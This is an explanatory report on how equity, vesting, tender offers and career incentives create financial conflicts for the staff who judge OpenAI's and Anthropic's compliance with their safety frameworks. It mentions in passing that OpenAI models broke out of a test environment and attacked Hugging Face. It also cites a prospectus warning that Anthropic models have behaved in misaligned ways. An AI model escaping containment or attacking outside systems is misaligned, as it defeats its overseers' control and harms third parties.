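# Financial conflicts of interest among staff who judge AI lab safety compliance

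## Who judges compliance with safety commitments, and how they are paid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, documents in which they promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and to protect, delay or withhold any that have them. A framework sets out which risks the developer tests for, which safeguards it requires and who decides. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea.

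A compliance judgement is a decision about whether a company has kept a safety commitment. It covers both the facts (what a model can do, how well a safeguard works) and what the commitment means. Most of the people who make these judgements, or advise on them, work for the developer. Evaluators run the tests and write the assessments, officers approve the assessments, and directors oversee the officers. The term "safety decision-maker" covers all of them.

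Many of the staff who judge an AI developer's compliance with its safety commitments receive part of their pay in the developer's shares. If they find that a model is too dangerous to release, they may lose money, because the finding can delay a product and the delay can lower the share price. This is a financial conflict of interest because their personal stake could influence a judgement they ought to make on other grounds, whether or not it does.

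A conflict of interest exists whether or not it affects the evaluator's judgment. An evaluator with a large shareholding who accurately reports an alarming result has a conflict but has shown no bias, while one with no shares can still be biased because she likes her colleagues or believes in the product. Misconduct, such as hiding a result, is a more serious charge than either and needs its own proof. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he alleged an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One can establish that an employee has a conflict by looking at what she owns and what she decides, without proving any such claim about the company's behaviour. A stake can also give a long-term shareholder reason to be strict, because a serious accident can hurt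 the share price more than a delay would.

### One judgement at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety framework is the Preparedness Framework. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest published version, although OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which matches its practices to Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", and the newer document refers to an appendix of the older one for how OpenAI makes release decisions.

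OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The concern is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

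In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a question like this goes first to the evaluators. They run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores the company has set in advance as signs that a model may have reached a given level. They are supposed to test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, using the best available supporting software, because an attacker would also try to get the most out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any remarks that affect how to interpret them.

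The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an exercise in which experts try to misuse the model. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones.

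The group only gives advice. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, and the members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. A member who holds up a launch therefore needs the same leaders who wanted the launch to reappoint them. This dependence is separate from any shares the member owns, but like share ownership, it would tend to discourage members from delaying launches.

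The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI (2025) described the committee's power more strongly in an update for that year's AI summit in Paris, saying it can delay a major release until the company resolves the safety concerns. Under either description, the committee checks decisions that others have prepared, relying largely on evidence that employees have gathered.

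OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had become its first model to be designated Critical. The company had earlier thought that Astra might reach that level, and *Path to Astra* states that after more tests it believed the model did. The designation brought heavier duties, and in August the company had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards. A review process full of people with a financial stake can therefore still reach a conclusion that burdens the company.

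There are two reasons not to put much weight on this single case. First, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the opposite finding would have been hard to defend. Second, the ability that leads to a Critical rating and triggers the safeguards can also be what customers want. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical too.

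OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the newest account of the process. It describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release, so one model now requires several compliance judgements. The company also pointed to its decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope. A blog post does not amend the framework, and "may" could be loose drafting, but taken literally it would mean that somebody also chooses which determinations the group sees.

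### The people in the posts

Sam Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, so the final decision was his unless he had designated someone else.

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in 2026. In July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and replied that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The two accounts differ over whether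 a team still exists, but agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI's governance document of May 2026 listed a Head of Preparedness among the officers who may propose changes to it, but the August reply mentions no one in that post.

Zico Kolter, a safety researcher, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, formerly of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined it in September 2026. Inside Philanthropy lists two other members: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency.

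The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that formally controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but has the right to observe the for-profit board's meetings, and Christiano is also a non-voting observer there. This arrangement dates from a 2025 agreement with Bonta. Fortune (2025) described the core of that agreement as a promise to put safety before financial considerations when making decisions about safety. The promise binds the company but does not by itself change what any employee in the chain owns. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

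### Anthropic

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The newest version it had listed by July was 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. In the first version, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee with special responsibility for the policy. It repeated the commitment to maintain the post in a later version, which has since been replaced. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy does not name the officer.

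That log does show how the company reaches and revises its judgements. Until its rewrite in February 2026, the policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models able to do a substantial part of AI research by themselves. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining what the company had done about them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then new, did not cross the threshold. The company added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

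Anthropic had already responded to this difficulty by committing to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model was found to cross the threshold. Part of the duty therefore no longer depended on the subjective judgment, and an evaluator who leaned towards "not crossed" could not prevent the report.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy with one based on published safety goals and on Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Employees can report suspected breaches through a channel that Anthropic widened that month to include informal questions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

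### Where the wording leaves room

A financial stake can only affect a judgement that could reasonably go more than one way. The frameworks leave room for such judgements because few of their rules set a precise limit. If a rule read "no release when the score exceeds 50", a shareholder and a non-shareholder would have little to disagree about.

Opinions can differ, first, about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets its indicative scores in advance, but the finding itself rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes views about how sound the tests were. The thresholds are defined in words. A model reaches High in biology if it gives "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches High in self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared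 with 2024, so OpenAI's staff must in effect estimate how much more productive they and their colleagues have become. Critical in cybersecurity involves working attacks on "many" hardened systems, with no number given. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

The standard for safeguards is also inexact. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI sets no figure for the risk that may remain. The group weighs the evidence in the Safeguards Report and also considers what other companies have released, since a dangerous model already on the market raises the baseline risk. If a rival releases such a model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it has rigorously confirmed the facts, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, says publicly what it is doing and stays more protective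 than the rival. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI's own people decide whether the first two are met, when a competitor has just gained an advantage. Under the framework, the group should also try to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

Someone also has to judge what a commitment means. Anthropic's version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of overall AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. If computing power also limits progress, researchers might become twice as productive while progress speeds up by much less. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first reading and said that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. A model would probably reach that threshold later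 than the other one. A shareholder's interest and the public's could diverge in a choice like this, though nothing suggests that money influenced it, and Anthropic may well have intended the first reading all along.

OpenAI's finding about Astra raised similar questions. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The September announcement had a section on the safeguards that Critical abilities require. People could disagree in good faith about whether that section counts as specifying a standard, whether "further development" covers only Astra or also its successors, and whether the expectation of an update binds anyone. The answers directly affect how soon a model reaches customers.

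In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance during its first year under the policy, and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for. It had also replaced some test tasks without changing the policy, although on one reading the policy required such a change. Anthropic concluded that these shortfalls posed minimal risk and that its policies needed more flexibility, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. It disclosed the shortfalls voluntarily, which counts in its favour. The three-day delay was minor, but the company itself identified the breach, judged how serious it was and changed the rule.

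Anthropic also has more discretion than before over the largest question, whether to pause. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. An optional pause leaves more to the judgment of the people deciding than a required one, so their incentives matter more.

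### Equity and when it becomes money

Equity is pay in the form of a stake in the company, and the type of equity affects how much the holder loses in a setback. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants it. If the fixed price is $40 and the share now trades at $50, the option yields a gain of $10, and a 20% fall in the share price eliminates that gain. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once she meets certain conditions, usually a period of continued work. She pays nothing for the share, so the same fall costs her 20%. OpenAI formerly used profit participation units, which gave the holder a claim on part of the company's future profits instead of a share. Their value also depended on the company's expected performance.

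Employees seldom own all of this equity from the first day. Granted equity becomes theirs on a vesting schedule, and those who leave early normally forfeit the unvested part.

Staff who own equity also cannot always sell it. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so staff often have to wait for a tender offer, in which holders may sell at a set price to the company or to chosen investors. These sales can be very large. OpenAI bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares in 2026, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). After a company lists on a stock exchange, its shares trade publicly, but a lock-up agreement may still bar employees and other insiders from selling for set periods. Anthropic listed in November 2026, while OpenAI was still preparing to list.

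The conflict created by holding shares also depends on how much of the company's value comes from AI. Nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell is AI, whereas Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also earns money from search advertising, video and cloud computing. Suppose, hypothetically, that two evaluators each hold $1 million in shares, and each makes a finding that cuts the value of the AI business by 10%. If the first evaluator's company does only AI, she loses $100,000. If AI makes up a fifth of the value of the second evaluator's parent company and the rest is unaffected, she loses $20,000. The second evaluator still has a conflict, but a smaller one. The difference narrows as the parent builds AI into its other products, because a delayed model then holds back search and cloud computing as well.

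## What a safety decision can cost the person who makes it

An evaluator's strict finding lowers the value of her shares only if the company acts on it. Often her finding will not change the outcome. Her superiors may overrule her, or they may have meant to hold the model back anyway. Suppose her shares are worth *H* and holding back a release would cut the price by a fraction *d*. Her expected loss from a strict judgement is then

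*H* × *d* × *q*

where *q* is the chance that her judgement is decisive, so that the company holds the model back if she is strict and releases it if she is lenient.

For example, if *d* is 5%, an evaluator with $2 million in shares and a one in twenty chance of being decisive expects to lose $5,000. An officer with the same shares who makes the final decision expects to lose $100,000. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, gives them the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that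 other companies' models already pose.

A delay can lower the share price because it postpones revenue while costs continue. Anthropic had committed to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Rivals can also use the time to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. The *d* in the formula is a lasting fall in the share price, so the evaluator loses nothing if the price recovers before she sells.

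### When holding back pays

Shareholders can also lose money when a company releases a dangerous model. Suppose that release leads with probability *p* to an incident that cuts the price by a fraction *s*, and that the evaluator still holds a fraction *r* of her shares when it happens. If her judgement is decisive, release costs her *H* × *p* × *s* × *r* on average, while holding back costs her *H* × *d*. Holding back leaves her better off only when

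*p* × *s* × *r* > *d*

The size of the holding drops out because it multiplies both sides, and *q* drops out too. Someone with $20,000 in shares and someone with $20 billion therefore need the same probability of an incident before holding back pays. The holding still determines how much money is at stake. With a *d* of 5%, the first person loses $1,000 and the second loses $1 billion.

In an illustrative case where *d* is 5% and *s* is 30%, an evaluator who will keep all her shares gains from holding back only if the chance of an incident is above 16.7%. If she will have sold half of them before an incident, the chance must be above 33.3%. The table gives the threshold under other assumptions, with *d* fixed at 5%.

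| Fall in price after an incident (*s*) | Keeps all her shares (*r* = 1) | Keeps half (*r* = 0.5) | Keeps a quarter (*r* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | never pays | never pays |
| 30% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Someone who expects to sell their shares soon therefore has much less financial reason to be careful than someone who must wait. Vesting schedules and lock-ups affect how long staff wait. With an *s* of 30%, an evaluator who will keep less than a sixth of her shares has no financial reason to hold back, even if she is certain that an incident will follow.

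The bottom row of the table matters most for catastrophic risk. A share cannot lose more than all its value, so *s* cannot exceed 100%. If a release has a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and kills thousands of people, a shareholder who keeps all her shares expects to lose 1% of their value by releasing and 5% by holding back, so her financial interest favours release. Safety frameworks exist largely for risks like this, with low probability and enormous harm.

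The condition also leaves out any harm to outsiders that never reaches the share price. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a company is worth $1 trillion and that an incident would cost its shareholders $300 billion and other people $700 billion, for which they receive no compensation. A delay costs shareholders $50 billion. Counting everyone's losses, holding back is worthwhile once the chance of an incident passes 5%, but for shareholders alone the figure is 16.7%. Anywhere between the two, the shareholder gains from a release that makes the world as a whole poorer. (The benefits of the model to its users would raise the 5% somewhat.)

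Two simplifications in the model favour caution. The first is that holding back removes the risk entirely. A delay may only lower it, in which case *p* should be the reduction in probability. The second is that the company would bear the blame for an incident. If a rival is about to release a similar AI model, the incident may happen anyway and hurt both companies' share prices.

### What officers and staff own

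Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), a profile published on the day of the company's listing, describes Kaplan as chief science officer, with responsibilities in model evaluation and risk reduction. Those responsibilities fit the post but do not establish that he still holds it.

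Anthropic's amended prospectus lists 242,351,170 Class A shares, the ordinary kind that the public can buy, for Kaplan at 30 September 2026, as Financial Express reports. The total includes some options and restricted stock units, so he may not own all of it outright. Before the listing, Mint valued the founders' planned sales at an assumed price of $74 a share, but the final offer price was $83, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the offering closed. At that price, Kaplan's listed holding is worth about $20.1 billion. He and the other founders each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, which would leave Kaplan with about $19.8 billion.

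A 5% fall would take nearly $1 billion off that stake. If Kaplan has since left the post and another co-founder has replaced him, that person would lose about the same amount, because each of the seven has between 241 million and 246 million shares. Amodei, who as chief executive makes the final determination jointly, has the most. The same policy bars outside reviewers of a Risk Report, and everyone above them in their own organisation, from having a financial interest in Anthropic.

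These sums may be a weaker guide to motive than their size suggests. Losing $1 billion would not change how a person with $19.8 billion lives, and the founders have also made revocable pledges to give away most of their equity. An evaluator who is counting on $100,000 to buy a house could feel much more pressure. But founders may care about the share price for reasons besides spending, such as status or control of money they intend to give away.

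Less is known about ordinary evaluators. Anthropic reported that its outstanding stock options had an intrinsic value of $98.205 billion at 30 June 2026, including $50.077 billion for vested options, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Intrinsic value is the estimated value of the shares minus the price at which the holders may buy them. Anthropic also reported $23.7 billion in unrecognised expense for restricted stock units, which it expected to charge against its profits over about 2.1 years on average.

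Both figures are totals, with no breakdown by person or team, so neither shows what an evaluator holds. The option figure uses an estimated share value from before the listing and leaves out shares that staff already own. The stock-unit figure is an accounting cost, which can differ widely from the units' market value.

An average would also be misleading. Dividing the option total by the 5,300 people who worked at Anthropic in September gives about $18.5 million each, but more than four in five of them joined after the end of 2024, when the company had only about 940 employees. Early employees could get options at much lower prices, so evaluators hired in 2022 and 2026 could do the same job with holdings that differ by a factor of a hundred.

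Anthropic's outstanding options expose their holders, on average, to nearly the same percentage losses as shares. Options can magnify a fall in the share price, as in the earlier example of a $40 option on a $50 share, but Anthropic's had an average exercise price of only $2.89. With the share at $83, a 5% fall cuts the value of an option with that exercise price by about 5.2%.

The best figure for an OpenAI officer's stake comes from the company's president, Greg Brockman, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial company. He put his stake at nearly $30 billion and said he had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is about 3.5% of the company, and a 5% fall in the valuation would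 cost him about $1.5 billion.

Brockman testified that OpenAI had granted him the stake in 2018, when its commercial success was uncertain, and that he took no part in the board's vote on it. Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that he called his pay "secondary to the mission". The date of the grant counters a suspicion about why he joined or stayed, but the conflict of interest depends on the stake's value when he makes a decision, not when he received it. Park's *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (2026) put his fortune at $25.5 billion in September, less than the value he had given in court for the OpenAI stake alone. Estimates can easily differ by billions because the shares have no public market.

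The Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, so Brockman's stake is better evidence of what a senior officer can own than of a conflict in any particular safety decision. It is not evidence of what OpenAI's evaluators own.

### Do shareholders gain from caution?

Shares could plausibly make safety staff more careful, because they give employees a reason beyond salary to prevent accidents. In the first of the 88 risk factors in its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved, and may again behave, in unintended or misaligned ways.

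Careful conduct may also raise a company's value directly. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the same sometimes happens with customers. If so, *d* could be small or even negative. If it is negative, a shareholder gains from holding back, whatever the chance of an incident.

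On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The shares rose $14.57 (15.9%) that day to close at $106.45, which would have added about $3.5 billion to the value of Kaplan's remaining stake.

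The rise in the share price is evidence against the assumption that a safety delay must hurt shareholders, but it is weak evidence about how much investors value caution, because other things could explain it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that over the preceding weekend, people in the industry had been passing on rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought them overblown. Investors who believed them may have bought the shares because they expected a more powerful model, which would have little to do with the delay. Nolan also reports that the shares were up about 7% when the market opened, so more than half of the rise came later in the day.

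The shares had also been volatile before the announcement. They closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and fell below $83 the following week (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*). A proper estimate of *d* would use many delays and compare Anthropic's rise with that of similar companies on the same day. With only one delay and a share that had traded for less than two weeks, nobody can separate the effect of the decision from other influences on the price.

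Amodei also said that no incident prompted the delay. An evaluator's finding that a safeguard has failed is bad news for investors in a way that a voluntary delay is not, so the price may react very differently. Amodei had announced the delay alongside proposals for laws that would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and investors could have welcomed those proposals.

The fall in share value after an incident, *s*, is even harder to estimate. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no public share price from which to measure *s*. The 30% in the worked example is an assumption, and the case for equity as a safety incentive depends heavily on it. If *s* is 10%, the chance of disaster must reach 50% before even an evaluator who keeps all her shares is better off financially holding back.

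People with large stakes sometimes make decisions they expect to be expensive. Amodei described Anthropic's recent delays as costly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Amodei has also pointed to strict filtering of biological questions, the delayed release of a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The blogger agrees that these choices came at substantial cost, but suspects that circumstances forced several of them. He contrasts them with a critic's list that includes enormous computing deals and the removal of Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow down or stop by itself. The costly choices show that a stake of $20 billion does not dictate every decision, but not how the same people would have decided without it.

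Anthropic's investors have limited power to force a faster release. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the board. But the share price still puts pressure on founders and staff through their own holdings. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes this decision to investor pressure. Another explanation is that a long wait puts a company at much less of a disadvantage when the law makes its rivals wait too.

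Shareholders may mind a delay most if it slows the use of AI to build better AI. In a separate post on the prospectus, thezvi interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. He also thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors who bought shares on that understanding could reasonably sell them if a safety officer blocked the plan.

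Even if accidents do destroy value, equity gives an evaluator much less reason to be honest about past breaches. Suppose she discovers that the company has already broken a commitment, and that reporting it would lower the share price by 5% for certain. If she stays silent and outsiders find out later, the price falls by 15%, because the company now looks dishonest as well. By the same reasoning as before, she is financially better off reporting only if the chance of discovery exceeds one third, or two thirds if she will have sold half her shares by then. These figures are also illustrative. The argument for equity tends to omit that a shareholder with a financial reason to prevent accidents also has one to hide a past breach that outsiders probably won't discover.

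### Salary, promotion and outside investments

A safety decision-maker can lose more than the value of her shares. An evaluator who blocks a popular launch may miss a promotion or a bonus, or lose her job and with it her unvested equity. An objection may lead to these losses even if her managers overrule it, because they may still resent it, whereas her judgement affects the value of her shares only if it is decisive.

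Call the expected career cost of a strict judgement *c*. Holding back now pays only when

*H* × *q* × (*p* × *s* × *r* − *d*) > *c*

Suppose the evaluator with $2 million in shares and a one in twenty chance of being decisive keeps all her shares, and the chance of an incident is 40%. With the same *d* and *s* as before, holding back saves shareholders 7% of the company's value on average, so her own expected gain from objecting is $7,000. If objecting adds a 2% chance of losing a year's pay of $400,000, it costs her $8,000 on average. She therefore does better by keeping quiet about a danger that shareholders would want her to report.

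The size of her holding now affects the result. With $4 million in shares, her expected gain would be $14,000, enough to outweigh the risk to her job. More equity makes strictness more attractive here because caution benefits shareholders. When shareholders would gain from release, more equity adds to the pressure from her career.

Salary and promotion may matter more than shares to a junior evaluator, because she is unlikely to determine the outcome. For the officer who makes the final decision, shares probably matter more than salary and promotion. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fall somewhere between, since their advice influences the decision and they depend on leadership for reappointment.

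Companies can reduce what staff stand to lose by making a safety decision. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, offers more than one recipient, and promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anonymity helps less with routine assessments, because managers usually know who ran the tests.

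Promotion need not depend on fast releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If such work leads to senior posts, ambitious employees have reason to do it well. But some of those who move may judge the work of former colleagues, or hope to rejoin them later.

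Outside investments can create a conflict even for someone who owns no shares in the developer. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* describes the clearest examples at OpenAI, which come from Brockman's testimony. He owned shares in Cerebras, a start-up that makes AI chips, while OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on Cerebras products, and he had argued that OpenAI should buy or merge with the start-up. He said he had told colleagues about the investment. He also has a stake in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman has invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together.

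A safety decision can reduce the value of shares in a developer's suppliers, because a developer that pauses training or delays a launch may need fewer chips and less electricity. A staff member who owns shares in both the developer and a supplier could therefore lose money on both, and selling the developer's shares would remove only part of the conflict.

Brockman also owns part of Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's private wealth. Altman gave him the stake in 2017, when it was worth $10 million. The head of Musk's family office wrote in an email at the time that the stake would give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". Brockman did not fully accept that description when Musk's lawyers asked about his loyalty. A tie like this could make an officer reluctant to oppose the chief executive on any subject, including safety, regardless of the share price.

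Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have similar conflicts, even though they sit on a nonprofit board. A director might own shares in OpenAI, in one of its suppliers or in a competitor that would benefit if OpenAI held a model back. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose interests could diverge from OpenAI's or depend on them. That is a reason to ask what the two companies buy from and sell to each other, but it is not evidence that he has judged any model leniently. Brockman's investments came to light because a lawyer questioned him under oath. To assess the committee in the same way, outsiders would need to know each member's holdings and business interests, and which decisions that member stepped aside from.

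## Vesting schedules, tender offers and lock-ups

Two evaluators with the same number of shares can face quite different pressures if they can sell at different times. Employers strongly influence this timing because they write the vesting schedules and, until the company goes public, control who may sell shares and when.

### Unvested equity

Vested shares lose value when the price falls, but an employee can lose unvested shares even while the price is rising, because she normally forfeits them if she resigns or the company dismisses her. Suppose an evaluator has $1.5 million in unvested shares, and an unwelcome finding raises her chance of dismissal by two percentage points. Her expected loss of equity is $30,000, compared with an expected loss of $8,000 if she only stood to lose a year's pay of $400,000. She faces this loss even if her managers overrule her and the share price doesn't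 change.

A rising share price makes it more expensive for staff to leave before their shares vest. Anthropic's offer price of $83 in November 2026 was 3.2 times the price at which its staff had sold shares in April, so an unvested grant worth $1 million in the spring was worth about $3.2 million at the listing. A new employer would have to offer about $2.2 million more than in the spring to replace it.

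Many grants also begin with a "cliff", an initial period when nothing vests. At Anthropic it lasts six months, according to NDTV. Take a hypothetical grant of $4 million that vests in equal monthly amounts over four years, with a six-month cliff. An employee who leaves after five months gets nothing, while one who leaves after six gets $500,000. An evaluator who discovers something alarming in her fifth month would therefore gain $500,000 by waiting a few weeks to resign over it. After the cliff, about $83,000 more vests each month.

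Unvested equity can also encourage caution, because it increases the fraction of shares that the evaluator still holds at the time of an incident (*r* in the expected-loss model). A long vesting schedule gives her more reason to prevent accidents, but also more reason to stay on good terms with her managers. These incentives conflict if her managers want to release a model that she thinks is dangerous.

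### OpenAI's tender offers

A private company that organises a tender offer can choose the buyer, decide who is eligible and cap what each person sells.

OpenAI has used these powers to favour people who stay. Its early offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*. Such a penalty falls heavily on safety researchers who resign in protest, because many of the jobs that suit them are at other AI developers. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's leaders on safety, quit in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and announced a move to Anthropic the same month, as Time reported. Under the old rules, such a move could count against a former employee who wanted to sell. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time,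 departing employees also risked losing their vested equity altogether.

In June 2024, after criticism, OpenAI told employees that current and former staff could take part equally in its annual offers. OpenAI only partly kept this promise in the next big sale. In December 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share. Sellers needed stock units issued more than two years earlier, so about 400 current and former employees were eligible, at a time when OpenAI employed more than 2,000 people. Each could sell up to $10 million of stock.

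Current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million of stock, but current employees had priority if sellers offered more than SoftBank wanted. Current employees were certain to be able to sell the full $10 million, while OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million. An evaluator with $10 million in eligible stock who resigned before the sale therefore put up to $8 million of immediate cash at risk, although she kept any shares she could not sell. The actual risk was smaller, because OpenAI put the total eligible stock at $2 billion. Even if everyone had offered as much as they could, only $400 million would have gone unsold.

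The sale also showed that staff can own shares in a competitor. Goldman pointed out that Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 to help found Anthropic, appeared to meet the criteria for selling any OpenAI shares they still owned. Anthropic declined to comment on whether its employees were taking part. An Anthropic officer with OpenAI shares would have a small financial interest in a rival's success, which could partly offset their own financial loss from holding back an Anthropic model.

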